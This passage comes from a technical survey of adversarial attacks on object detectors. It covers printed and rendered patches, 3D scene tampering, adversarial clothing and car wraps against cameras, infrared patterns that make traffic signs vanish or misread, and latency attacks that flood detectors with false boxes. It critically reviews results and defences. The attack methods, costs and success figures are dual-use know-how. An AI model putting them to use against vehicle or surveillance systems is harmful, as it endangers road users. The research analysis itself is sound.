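x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

The attacker can choose any printable colours for p, but the area where m is 1 is limited. A patch of 120 × 120 pixels covers 8.3% of a 416 × 416 image, but it could cover up to 60% of a pedestrian's box measuring 100 × 200 pixels. Some of a patch's effect may therefore come from hiding the object. A printed square also fills only a quarter as many pixels when the camera is twice as far away.

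### Expectation over transformation

A patch that works in one photograph may fail when the camera moves a metre. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by optimizing the patch for its average effect over many simulated views:

minimise E[L(t(x′))] over all p, with t drawn at random from T

T is a set of transformations, such as rotations and changes in size or brightness. L is a loss that falls as the attack succeeds, such as the detector's confidence that a person is present. Suppose patch A leaves that confidence at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.75 in three views, while patch B leaves it at 0.20 in all three. The averages are 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B, so B is the better patch under EOT.

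Anish Athalye and colleagues introduced EOT for image classifiers in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018). In passages quoted by Best Practice AI, they describe optimizing the texture of 3D models over different camera distances, positions, rotations and background colours. They then 3D-printed a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, and photographed each 100 times.

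An attacker has to decide which transformations to include. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026) uses transformations chosen for a car approaching a traffic sign: perspective changes of up to 35 degrees, rotations of up to 6 degrees, lightness changes of up to 20%, shifts of up to 5 pixels, motion blur, and signs as small as 18 × 18 pixels. It leaves out more complicated effects because including too many transformations makes it hard to find any pattern that works.

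EOT can produce a good average even when the attack fails in some views, as with a patch that leaves confidences of 0, 0 and 0.45. Its simulation may also misrepresent how printers and cameras change colours. Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues point out in *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images* that most research stays digital and so skips this step. For a black-box attacker, each extra view also requires an extra query.

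### In image files: PatchBandit

PatchBandit, the attack presented in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* in June 2026, needs confidence scores but no surrogate. It tries to suppress the class that the detector reports with the highest confidence in an image, and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a location from a grid. A simple statistical model predicts how well each location will work from how close it is to an object, how much texture it has and whether it touches the image's border. The attack draws the model's weights at random from a range that narrows as results come in, so it explores widely at first and later favours places that have worked.
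2. Update the patch's colours with NES.
3. If the score has stopped falling for a set number of rounds, enlarge the patch and continue.

An attack succeeds if the detector's highest confidence in the class anywhere in the image drops by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or below. The test uses the plain image, without averaging over simulated views. An attack can succeed even if the detector still finds the object but labels it as another class, as when a patch changed the label from boat (0.91 confidence) to cat (0.92).

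| Detector | Success | Median patch area | Median queries | Success, fixed patch of 14.8% | Success, fixed patch of 3.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% | 1,079 | 71.1% | 48.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% | 177 | 79.6% | 66.2% |
| YOLOS (transformer) | 59.1% | 8.3% | 290 | 55.4% | 36.0% |

Growing the patch gradually worked better than either fixed size, and the typical patch on Faster R-CNN was only about 40 × 40 pixels in a 416 × 416 image. The learned choice of location seems to matter less, because a variant that ignored the location features did slightly better on YOLOv5 (78.9%) and YOLOS (61.3%).

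The paper gives two different median query counts for YOLOv5 (1,079 and 49) and for Faster R-CNN (177 and 8). The smaller numbers are probably rounds of 22 queries, with one more query for the clean image, since 49 × 22 + 1 = 1,079 and 8 × 22 + 1 = 177. For YOLOS, a transformer, the paper gives 290 in both places. If that is also a number of rounds, the true median is about 6,400 queries, and YOLOS was much harder to attack than it appears from the table.

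This also changes the paper's comparison with an earlier black-box patch attack by Raz Lapid and colleagues, which used about 110,000 queries. The paper describes PatchBandit as using over three orders of magnitude fewer queries, but at 1,079 queries it uses about 100 times fewer. Lapid's patch is also reusable, whereas PatchBandit starts again for every image.

The paper also lists a confidence drop of 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, which is inconsistent with its claim that 89.7% of attacks achieved a drop of at least 0.25. The published comparisons don't include a plain grey square of the same size, which would show how much of the effect comes from covering the object.

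### Patches that draw a transformer's attention

*Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) presents LQA, a transfer attack that trains a patch with full access to DETR and then applies it to other transformer detectors. The "query" in the title refers to the queries inside a transformer's attention layers, not to submitting images to a target.

The attention weights at each location in DETR's encoder add up to 1, so if a patch attracts 0.7 of the weight, only 0.3 is left for the object and the rest of the scene. Earlier patches were designed to attract attention from the whole image. LQA targets locations inside the object's box, because attention tends to be strongest between nearby parts of the same object. It also reduces the contribution of everything except the patch in the decoder. Jayasundara and colleagues' attack does roughly the opposite,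 spreading attention evenly across locations.

The paper reports that LQA beat the best of five other attacks by up to 18.38% in tests on five transformer detectors and two datasets. That figure measures LQA's gain over another attack, so it can't be compared with PatchBandit's 59.1% on YOLOS. An attacker who leaves a printed patch by the road could use LQA more easily than PatchBandit, which needs the target's scores for the exact image it attacks.

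### In rendered scenes: ComplicitSplat

*ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) altered whole objects, but only inside 3D scene files. The attack targets 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that turns photographs of a place into a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs that a computer can render from any angle. Robotics and driving researchers use such scenes to train and test systems, and many are free to download. Each blob's colour can vary with the viewing direction, a feature meant to reproduce reflections.

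The attacker downloads a scene and renders it from many positions. An image generator then edits about 25 of the views from a chosen direction, for instance by covering a car in grass. Finally, the attacker adjusts the blobs that make up the scene until it matches the edited views from that direction and the original views from everywhere else. The car can then look like grass from above but normal from the ground. The process takes about 36 minutes on one data-centre GPU and requires no queries to any detector.

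Hull and colleagues tested two scenes, a car from overhead and a stop sign from the front. They counted an attack as successful when a detector found the object in the original view with a confidence of at least 0.5 but missed or misclassified it in the altered view. The table gives success rates in percent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Detector | Car as grass | Car as road | Stop sign as clock | Stop sign as football |
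|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 42.9 (34.1–51.6) | 11.1 (5.6–16.7) | 48.0 (39.0–56.9) | 19.5 (13.0–26.8) |
| YOLOv5 | 64.7 (56.3–73.1) | 31.1 (23.5–39.5) | 48.3 (39.2–57.5) | 40.0 (30.8–48.3) |
| YOLOv8 | 98.0 (94.0–100) | 100 (100–100) | 58.1 (48.7–66.7) | 47.9 (38.5–56.4) |
| YOLOv11 | 57.6 (47.8–67.4) | 81.5 (72.8–89.1) | 63.2 (53.5–71.9) | 51.8 (43.0–60.5) |
| Faster R-CNN | 87.7 (78.5–95.4) | 89.2 (81.5–95.4) | 83.8 (76.2–90.5) | 46.7 (37.1–56.2) |
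| DETR | 75.4 (63.2–86.0) | 42.1 (29.8–54.4) | 53.9 (45.3–62.5) | 38.3 (30.5–46.9) |

The intervals are too narrow, as Hull and colleagues acknowledge, because neighbouring views are nearly the same picture. The interval for YOLOv8 on the road-coloured car is 100 to 100 only because the method resamples the observed results, which included no failures. Even if the views were independent, 50 successes in 50 would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 93%. There were only 50 views because YOLOv8 detected the unaltered car in only that many, compared with 126 for YOLOv3.

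Hull and colleagues say that grass works better than road because it contrasts more with the car's normal look. Grass did work better in the pooled results (65.4% versus 50.7%), but road worked at least as well against YOLOv8, YOLOv11 and Faster R-CNN. It is therefore hard to predict from one detector's results which disguise will defeat another detector.

All of these are rendered views. Some of the scenes come from photographs of real places, but the attacker alters the scene file. Hull and colleagues leave printed or painted objects to future work. The people at risk are developers who run a detector on a downloaded scene and trust the result.

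### In print: a bottle, a car and some T-shirts

Physical tests have long been the weak part of this research. A review covered by Biometric Update in 2021 found that the field's real-world testing was minimal and "often conducted as an afterthought or demo".

PatchBandit's physical test is also small, with four photographs of one printed patch on bottles, taken from 40 to 54 centimetres away. YOLOv5 labelled the original bottle a chair in one shot and a television in another. When the patch was moved to two new bottles, YOLOv5 still detected a bottle, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but put the box in the wrong place. Neither result would count as a success in the paper's digital test, which requires a confidence of 0.10 or less. The pilot does show that a digitally optimized patch can still work when printed, at close range.

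The noRecognition project targets surveillance cameras. Its developer, security professional Bill Swearingen, ran 31.7 million digital tests to find clothing patterns that confuse 11 models, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). Swearingen says beating a single model is "a solved problem for me", and that he is now searching for one pattern that works across many.

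The figures deserve some caution because the most detailed account of the project's research page comes from a hobbyist site, hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026). Only five of the 11 models detect people; the others find or recognize faces. One of the five came from the firmware of a commercial camera, so part of the search had white-box access. In simulation, garments that covered the whole body prevented this model from detecting the wearer in 148 of 240 tests, or 61.7%. The tests used people who were not part of the optimization.

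The project also scores each pattern against a solid black garment of the same shape, the kind of control that PatchBandit lacks. If the black garment hides 10% of wearers and the pattern hides 65%, the project credits the pattern with 55 percentage points. But the account doesn't give the black garment's score for the 61.7% result, so covering the body may explain some of that result.

Real fabric folds and stretches as the wearer walks, and fine detail disappears at a distance. In *Project noRecognition*, Paganini (2026) describes the results as promising but with "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use". Testing 31.7 million patterns in simulation doesn't close those gaps and may widen them, because picking the best by simulated score also favours patterns that score well because of errors in the simulation.

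In August 2026, Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose number-plate readers are common in the United States. TechSpot quoted Swearingen as saying afterwards, "We proved it was effective." Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, adds that the camera recorded the car but its software logged nothing, and that the wheels were hard to disguise. This was a test on a deployed product, which few academic papers can offer, but it involved one car and one camera. The reports don't state how many passes the car made or give a result for the same car without the wrap.

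The security expert Bruce Schneier worries that such clothing is "mostly security theater", and writes in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) that there is no reason to trust it without serious testing. Independent testing will be difficult, because noRecognition keeps its strongest patterns private so that camera operators can't train their models on them. On the related problem of face recognition, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested disguises in real life and concluded in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* that digital attacks work well but miss the complexity of live systems.

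### On the road: an infrared torch and a printed film

The best physical evidence comes from Zimmer and colleagues, who presented their attack at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They print a pattern of dark squares on transparent film and put it in front of an infrared torch aimed at a traffic sign. People can't see the light, but a camera without an infrared filter records it, mostly as extra red. The equipment costs less than $50 and fits in a box 20 centimetres long.

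The attacker finds the pattern with a random search much like Square Attack, but the squares stay the same size, and the search moves many of them at first and fewer later. For the physical tests, Zimmer and colleagues combined this search with EOT and allowed 2,500 queries, which took about four minutes per pattern.

They tested five attack goals. Four target a classifier that identifies a sign after another model has located it, and the last targets a detector directly. In the table, the digital column covers tests with simulated infrared light, and the other columns cover tests on real signs. For the moving tests, the table gives the share of video frames in which the attack worked.

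| Goal | Digital | Indoors | Outdoors | Driving, 10 km/h | Driving, 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as the lowest | 95.6% | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as the highest | 99.8% | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 73.4% | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong sign | 94.9% | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

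Attack success rates here are nearly the same in physical and digital tests, which is unusual. This is partly because the physical tests were narrower. Each static result comes from ten patterns for one pair of signs, and even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. The digital tests covered many more signs, with fewer queries for each.

It was also easy to find patterns that hid a sign. In a digital comparison on YOLOv8, a single random arrangement of squares hid the sign in 67% of cases on average, and optimizing the arrangement raised this to 98%. The detector was evidently vulnerable to this kind of pattern even without optimization, much as segmentation models were to stripes.

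Ambient brightness is the main limit. The static tests took place at about 1,000 lux, similar to a heavily overcast day, and the torch produced clearly visible patterns only up to 1,100 lux. Ordinary daylight often exceeds 10,000 lux. In simulation at 5,000 lux, the success rate for hiding signs fell to 84.5% on YOLOv8 and 56.3% on Faster R-CNN, and the success rate for making stop signs register as speed limit signs was only 1.3%. Car headlights made no difference, because regulations keep most of their light below the height of a sign.

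The frame percentages also don't show how a car would respond. At 10 km/h, the detector still found the "hidden" sign in about one frame in five, and a system that stores the signs it detects might need only a few of those detections. Misreadings were more consistent. In one 163-frame video, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer in all but one frame.

Zimmer and colleagues trained the target models themselves and mounted their own camera in the car, so they tested the attack on the road but not against any manufacturer's system. They measured transfer between models only digitally, where it was high for hiding signs (about 93% between YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN) and lower for classifiers (56% to 77%).

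### Counting shapes to catch the attack

An infrared filter would block the light, but it also makes a camera worse in the dark. Zimmer and colleagues instead propose running the Segment Anything model on the sign, counting the regions it finds, and raising an alarm if there are too many. The check relies on the squares adding many edges to a sign that normally has only a few simple shapes.

On still images, with an alarm threshold of 22 regions, the check accepted all 54 clean signs and missed about 2% of 400 attacked ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, was 99%. On images from the moving car, F1 fell to 85%. The check missed 25.3% of attacked images and wrongly rejected 3.4% of clean ones, or about one false alarm a second at 30 frames per second while a clean sign is in view.

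Small, distant signs yield fewer regions, so the moving test needed a threshold of 9 instead of 22. A real car would have to adjust the threshold as it approached. Zimmer and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the same images they report results on, which probably makes the results look better than they would on new images. They don't report an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about the check could add the number of regions to the search's loss and look for patterns with fewer, larger shapes.

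## Are real-time models easier to fool or to slow down?

Vehicles and drones need small, fast detectors, and a smaller network might have fewer features left to rely on when an attack disrupts some of them. Comparing a fast model with a slow one can't show whether size is responsible, because the two usually also differ in architecture, input resolution, training data and compression. If the system has a deadline, an attacker can also slow the detector until it misses the deadline, instead of causing wrong detections.

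### Does a smaller model lose more accuracy?

Nguyen and colleagues at A*STAR, Singapore's research agency, ran the closest thing to a controlled test, which included four sizes of RTMDet, a family of real-time detectors. They built perturbations with EBAD at ε = 10, using four surrogates and queries to a fifth model, RetinaNet, then tested the finished images on other detectors. The table shows the percentage fall in mAP, at an IoU threshold of 0.5 in the first two columns and for the main COCO score in the last two.

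| Detector | Random noise | Attack, all objects | Attack, small objects | Attack, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTMDet, tiny | 3.8 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 12.9 |
| RTMDet, medium | 4.1 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 10.2 |
| RTMDet, large | 3.8 | 9.9 | 23.3 | 8.3 |
| RTMDet, extra large | 3.8 | 9.8 | 19.2 | 7.2 |
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 5.5 | 25.5 | 33.2 | 26.9 |

Model size made little difference overall. The tiny model lost nearly twice as much as the largest one on large objects, but it lost the least on small objects, possibly because the few small ones it detects are easy. DETR, which is older and slower, lost more than twice as much as any RTMDet model, though it shares a backbone with some of the models used to build the attack.

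The attack was also weak. Random noise of the same strength caused about a third of the RTMDet losses. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, by contrast, OSFD cut the mAP of YOLOX, another fast detector, by 84%. A stronger attack might show clearer differences between the four sizes.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested YOLOv3 with two backbones, the standard Darknet-53 and the lighter MobileNet-V2. An attacker with full access to the model cut the lighter version's mAP by 43% and the standard version's by 23%. Attacks crafted on six other detectors cut mAP by an average of 4.4% for the lighter version and 5.1% for the standard one. The lighter model was therefore easier to fool only when the attacker had full access to it. The two backbones differ in design as well as size, and this test used only 500 images.

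A faster model does save the attacker time, because most attacks run the target or a surrogate many times. Ten steps of TOG, a white-box attack, cut the mAP of both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN by more than half, but took 0.85 seconds per image on YOLOv3 and 3.86 on Faster R-CNN.

There is less evidence on input resolution, and lowering it could make a model easier or harder to fool. Shrinking the image can erase a fine perturbation, but it also makes a distant pedestrian smaller, and small objects were affected most in the A*STAR tests. Vulnerability also doesn't rise or fall steadily across YOLO versions. ComplicitSplat's car disguises worked better on YOLOv8 than on YOLOv3 or YOLOv11.

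### YOLO11 and RT-DETR on printed patches

Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of CNN and Vision Transformer Object Detectors*, compared two current real-time models, RT-DETR and the medium-sized YOLO11, on APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed adversarial patches in real scenes. RT-DETR scored slightly higher on both of the paper's mAP measures (0.17 against 0.15, and 0.13 against 0.12). It also produced more "robust detections" (1,417 against 1,052), but it made more misclassifications (406 against 123).

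The paper concludes that RT-DETR is better at preserving detections and YOLO11 at avoiding wrong labels. By its counts, 22% of RT-DETR's detections had the wrong class, compared with 10% of YOLO11's. But a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 in mAP could exist without any patches. The reported results don't include clean scores on matching scenes, which are needed to tell which model the patches hurt more. Both models are fast, so this mainly compares their architectures.

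### Why extra boxes take time

In the ordinary versions of YOLO, the network does the same amount of work on every image of a given size. NMS doesn't, because it compares boxes in pairs, and n boxes form n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

- 100 candidates: 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 comparisons
- 10,000 candidates: 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 comparisons

A hundred times as many boxes therefore need about 10,000 times as many comparisons, but the delay grows more slowly at first. In *Overload*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that fixed overheads dominate when there are few boxes, and that the time grows with the square of their number only beyond a point that depends on the GPU. In their tests with artificial boxes, adding candidates increased the time up to 20-fold, while changing how many survived NMS changed it only about twofold.

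*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) describes the worst case as factorial, which would be vastly slower, but this seems to be a mistake. If each round of NMS removes only one box, the comparisons from each round are added, not multiplied, so the total is (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1, which is the same n(n − 1)/2.

### Phantom Sponges: one pattern for a whole video

Phantom Sponges was the first attack designed to slow down a complete detection pipeline. It adds one universal perturbation to every frame. The loss has three terms. The first raises the confidence of rejected candidates until they pass the threshold, the second shrinks the boxes so that they overlap less and survive more rounds of NMS, and the third preserves the detections of real objects so that nobody notices the attack.

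Adding more candidates conflicts with preserving the original detections. On driving images, YOLOv5s normally sent about 80 candidates to NMS. A version of the pattern that kept 77% of the original detections raised this to 9,000, and NMS took 13 milliseconds instead of 2.2. A stronger version with no term for preserving objects raised the count to 19,200 and the NMS time to 37 milliseconds, but kept only 18% of the original detections.

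Shapira and colleagues used the stronger version for their video test, on an NVIDIA Quadro T1000 GPU. The time per frame rose from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which lowered the rate from about 40 frames per second to 16. This slowdown is often what matters for meeting a deadline, but losing four-fifths of the objects is a more urgent problem for a detector.

The pattern also needed white-box access to the model it targeted. A pattern made for YOLOv5s produced no delay on YOLOv3 or YOLOv4. A pattern trained on all three models slowed each of them, which helps an attacker who can list the likely targets. YOLOv4 resisted the attack better than YOLOv5. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to its extra training on ImageNet, although the two versions differ in other ways.

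### Overload: more boxes on weaker hardware

Overload drops the terms for box size and overlap and only raises confidence across the image, because the number of candidates matters most. It divides the image into a grid and shifts the attack away from cells that are already full of objects or where it can't create more. Like Phantom Sponges, it has full access to the model, but it makes a new perturbation for each image.

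Chen and colleagues ran the attack on an NVIDIA Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras. The median time for YOLOv5s, including NMS, rose from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds. For YOLOv5n, a smaller model from the same family, it rose from 11.5 to 128.9 milliseconds. The attack was also less reliable against the smaller model, creating more than 20,000 candidates on just over 60% of images, compared with over 90% for YOLOv5s.

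The next table gives average times per image for YOLOv5s in a continuous stream.

| Hardware | Normal images | Attacked images | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson NX | 23 ms | 230 ms | 10× |
| GTX 1080 Ti | 11 ms | 62 ms | 5.6× |
| A10 | 14 ms | 52 ms | 3.7× |
| A100 | 16 ms | 54 ms | 3.4× |

When each image takes 230 milliseconds to process, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 3.2 metres between results, instead of about 30 centimetres. Attacking a quarter of the images slowed the Jetson to 12 frames per second. The attack is noticeable because it also reduced mAP to almost zero.

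A faster GPU reduces the delay but doesn't remove it. In *Can't Slow me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured processing time and found that small Jetson boards run short of computing power, while desktop GPUs spend most of that time moving data between the GPU and the main processor.

These delays may not carry over to other systems. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent re-test by Monteuuis and colleagues of four NMS attacks, including Phantom Sponges and Overload, on 15 YOLO models and seven hardware platforms. The attacks didn't transfer between YOLO versions or even between sizes of one version, and the universal patterns failed on images from a different dataset. However, Overload still worked on models compressed to 8-bit integers. Three defences each removed the attacks' effect on the number of boxes left after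 NMS, but the delay depends on the number of boxes going in.

### Steal Now and Attack Later: invented objects without access

An attacker who sees only the final boxes can't tell how close the rejected candidates came to passing the threshold, so there is little to guide an attempt to create more. The Overload researchers later tackled this problem. In Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Steal Now and Attack Later*, the attacker collects convincing objects in advance and hides them in the target image:

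1. Run about 500 public photographs through any detector and save the image regions where it finds objects.
2. Divide the target image into a grid, and paste saved objects into cells where the target model reports too few.
3. Shrink the changes towards the budget ε and query the model again. If a cell no longer contains a detection, try another object there.
4. Repeat with a tighter limit each time, going back to an earlier version if too many false objects disappear.

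The attack counts as successful if it adds more than 20 objects within 4,000 queries. The table gives the success rates on 100 images when the attack uses objects saved from COCO.

| Target | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 8% | 15% | 81% |
| FCOS | 5% | 12% | 49% |
| RetinaNet | 3% | 9% | 37% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2% | 10% | 35% |
| DETR | 1% | 7% | 29% |
| Google's vision service | 0% | 0% | 15% |
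| SSD300 and Microsoft's Azure service | 0% | 0% | 0% |

YOLOv8, the fastest modern model tested, was the easiest to fill with false objects, but the attack never worked on the older SSD300, which is also fast. SSD is poor at finding small objects, and Azure discards them, so neither reported the many tiny objects the attack relies on. At ε = 8, the usual budget for a faint change, the attack hardly worked on any model.

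Collecting the objects costs less than $3 in rented GPU time, and the attacker can reuse them. The average attack costs less than $1, according to the paper. Against Google's service, a full run of 4,000 queries would cost $6 at the quoted price of $1.50 per thousand, and could take 11 hours at ten seconds per request.

Chen and colleagues present this as a latency attack, but they counted objects and didn't measure delay. Twenty extra boxes are far fewer than the 20,000 candidates that Overload used to slow a Jetson. The result is better evidence that a black-box attacker can make a detector report nonexistent objects than that the attacker can slow it down.

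Response time might eventually fill part of this gap. The survey by Gu and colleagues cites work by Biton and colleagues showing that the running time of NMS leaks information about the hidden candidates, which can help label-only attacks. The attacker would have to separate that signal from timing changes caused by ordinary variation in the machine's load.

### Would a cap on boxes solve the problem?

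If delay is the only concern, an operator could limit it effectively by passing only the 1,000 highest-scoring candidates to NMS. This caps the work at 499,500 comparisons, compared with 288 million for 24,000 candidates. Most ordinary images have far fewer than 1,000 candidates, so the limit would not affect them.

Researchers on both sides object that a cap can discard real objects. If false boxes score higher than a pedestrian's box, they fill the list and the pedestrian disappears, so the attack produces a wrong answer instead of a late one. Wang and colleagues add that a single limit is hard to choose for crowd counting or busy traffic. A time limit has a similar flaw, since stopping the detector halfway through a frame also leaves the system without an answer. Wang and colleagues instead retrained the detector on attacked images, with extra weight on the background, where false objects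 tend to form first. This raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on a Jetson Orin NX.

### Detectors without NMS

Detectors without NMS can now run in real time on small devices, although Wang and colleagues described them as far from real-time in 2024. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR on a Jetson AGX Orin, where the smallest YOLO26 model and a tracker together normally took about 6 milliseconds per frame. It then attacked all three detectors with universal perturbations made with full access to each model. The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal, so removing NMS removed the processing time that Phantom Sponges and Overload exploit.

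The delay moved to the tracker, the program that follows each object from frame to frame. A tracker compares every new detection with every object it is already following, so 10 tracks and 10 detections need 100 comparisons, while 30 of each need 900. Finding the best overall match can take even more computation. False detections may also become false tracks, which the tracker keeps for a while and compares with new detections in later frames. TrackFlood therefore creates many detections and spreads them out so that they don't merge into one track.

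The table shows how much the total time per frame grew on driving videos from the KITTI dataset. The numbers in brackets are the share of frames that missed a 33-millisecond deadline. ByteTrack and OC-SORT are common trackers.

| Detector | ByteTrack, ε = 8 | ByteTrack, ε = 32 | OC-SORT, ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, smallest | 1.47× (0%) | 6.90× (62%) | 13.54× (100%) |
| YOLO26, smallest | 1.18× (0%) | 3.10× (0%) | 5.09× (72%) |
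| RT-DETR, large | 1.09× (0%) | 1.90× (26%) | 2.19× (78%) |

At the usual budget, the attack had a measurable effect but caused no missed deadlines with these trackers. At twice that budget, ByteTrack still met every deadline, but OC-SORT missed 69% of them with YOLO26 and 17% with YOLOv10. RT-DETR's multipliers are low partly because the detector itself accounts for most of the total running time, so a delay in the tracker adds proportionally little. In one run at ε = 8, RT-DETR's detections rose from 23 to 65 per frame and the tracker took 2.2 times as long, the largest tracker slowdown of the three detectors, but the total time grew by only 22%.

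Gu and colleagues also tried capping the number of detections passed from the detector to the tracker. For RT-DETR, a cap of ten per frame cut the slowdown from 8% to 1% but discarded 58% of the detections on clean images. YOLO26 outputs fewer objects, so the same cap kept 95% of its detections on clean images, and it reduced the slowdown from 17% to 10%. Neither trade looks attractive at ε = 8, where no deadline was at risk, and they didn't test the cap against the stronger attacks that caused missed deadlines. An attacker who knew about the cap could also try to give false objects higher scores than real ones, as with a cap before NMS.

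## How is robustness measured, and when do the numbers mislead?

Researchers report the damage from attacks as a drop in mAP, an attack success rate, a number of false boxes or milliseconds of added delay. Two papers that use the same name for a measure may calculate it differently. A model's score after an attack can also mislead, since it may be low because of a quirk of the test or high only because the attack was weak.

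### One image, several scores

The mAP on attacked images combines missed objects, wrong labels, misplaced boxes and false boxes in one number. Winter and colleagues add two measures that help to separate them:

- APloc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a bus labelled "car" still counts as found.
- The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. For each object, it uses the most confident box with an IoU above 0.5.

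Suppose an image has ten objects. After an attack, the detector gets six right, misclassifies two and misses two. CSR is 6/10 = 0.6. Class-agnostic recall, the share of objects found under any label, is 8/10 = 0.8. APloc depends on this recall, but it also falls when false boxes have higher confidence than correct ones.

Winter and colleagues describe CSR as independent of localization failures, but by their formula a missed object lowers it just as much as a mislabelled one. Of the eight objects found here, 75% have the right label. CSR is therefore best read alongside APloc. EBAD, which tries to change labels, cut YOLOv3's CSR by 51.0% and its APloc by only 19.5%. OSFD cut APloc from 79.6 to 5.2 and CSR from 85.8 to 25.6. The detector still found and correctly labelled about a quarter of the objects, so the low APloc suggests that most of its boxes were false detections or duplicates, which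 do not affect CSR.

Studies can also report misses and false alarms directly. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a study of radar images, reports both alongside mAP. Its patch made the detector miss 41.3% of objects and report about one false object per image, compared with 30.4% and 0.67 for an older patch.

### What counts as a successful attack

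In the ten-object example, the attack success rate is 100% if the attacker needs to spoil only one object and 0% if all ten must go. If each object counts separately, it is 40%. Published definitions vary at least as much:

| Attack | Definition of success | Result on the ten-object image |
|---|---|---|
| EBAD | The chosen object gets the chosen wrong class, in a box with IoU above 0.3 | Success only if the attacker chose one of the two mislabelled objects and its new label |
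| PRFA | No reported box has both the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 | Failure |
| P³A | At least one person has no box touching them | Success if a missed object is a person and no other box touches them |
| Steal Now and Attack Later | More than 20 false objects appear | Failure |

A success rate of 60% under one definition therefore can't be ranked against 40% under another.

### When mAP and missed pedestrians diverge

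Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define P³A in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* and argue that mAP exaggerates the danger patches pose to pedestrians. A patch may break one good box into several partial ones, or leave a single box around the person's upper body. If no box reaches an IoU of 0.5, mAP counts the person as missed and the boxes as false alarms, even though a car would probably still brake for the person.

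Their alternative, the practical attack success rate (PASR), is the share of images in which at least one person has no overlapping box. P³A reached a PASR of up to 52% on unseen models. However, the formula as written doesn't check the class of the overlapping box, so a box around a parked car can count as detecting the pedestrian beside it. Crowded images also give the attacker more chances, because one missed person is enough.

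mAP can also understate the harm. It depends on the order of the confidence scores, and the standard COCO evaluation includes boxes with very low scores. Suppose an attack halves every score, so that a pedestrian's box falls from 0.40 to 0.20. The order is the same and mAP doesn't change, but a system that discards boxes below 0.25 no longer reports the pedestrian.

The number of boxes a detector outputs can hide a loss of accuracy. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked EMS-YOLO, a detector built from a spiking neural network, which passes information in brief pulses and suits low-power chips. With full access to the model and ε = 8, a ten-step attack cut its mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from 0.528 to 0.042, but the detector still output 71% as many boxes as before. In one image, it output five correct boxes before the attack and five wrong ones after. An alarm triggered only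 by disappearing boxes could miss this failure. The same attack removed 99.6% of the boxes from YOLOv3-tiny, an ordinary non-spiking network.

This happened on only one of the four spiking detectors tested, and a stronger attack removed 89% of that detector's boxes too. The box count also uses a higher confidence threshold (0.25) than mAP does (0.001).

### Query curves

A query curve shows the share of images on which an attack has succeeded after a given number of queries. An operator who blocks users after 50 queries can use it to find the attack's success rate at that limit. DPAttack's success rate on Faster R-CNN was 43.5% at 50 queries and 70.5% at 1,000.

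The average number of queries can't replace a curve showing how the success rate rises with the number of queries. Against a VGG-16 image classifier, Square Attack needed 31 queries on average, but the median was one. At least half of its successful attacks needed only the stripes it starts with, while a few difficult images raised the average.

Average query counts also tend to leave out failed attempts, which favours attacks that succeed only on easy images. In a comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues on another classifier, Inception v3, a random search called SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack averaged 1,100. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images where every tested attack succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

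Robustness also needs to be measured across a range of perturbation budgets (ε). *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that an attack may do well at one ε and badly at another, and describes curves that plot a model's accuracy against ε. UCD, the universal attack on SAM 3, had almost no effect at ε = 4/255 but removed two-thirds of the mask AP at 8/255, so a test at 4/255 alone would have made the model look robust to it.

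### How visible is the change?

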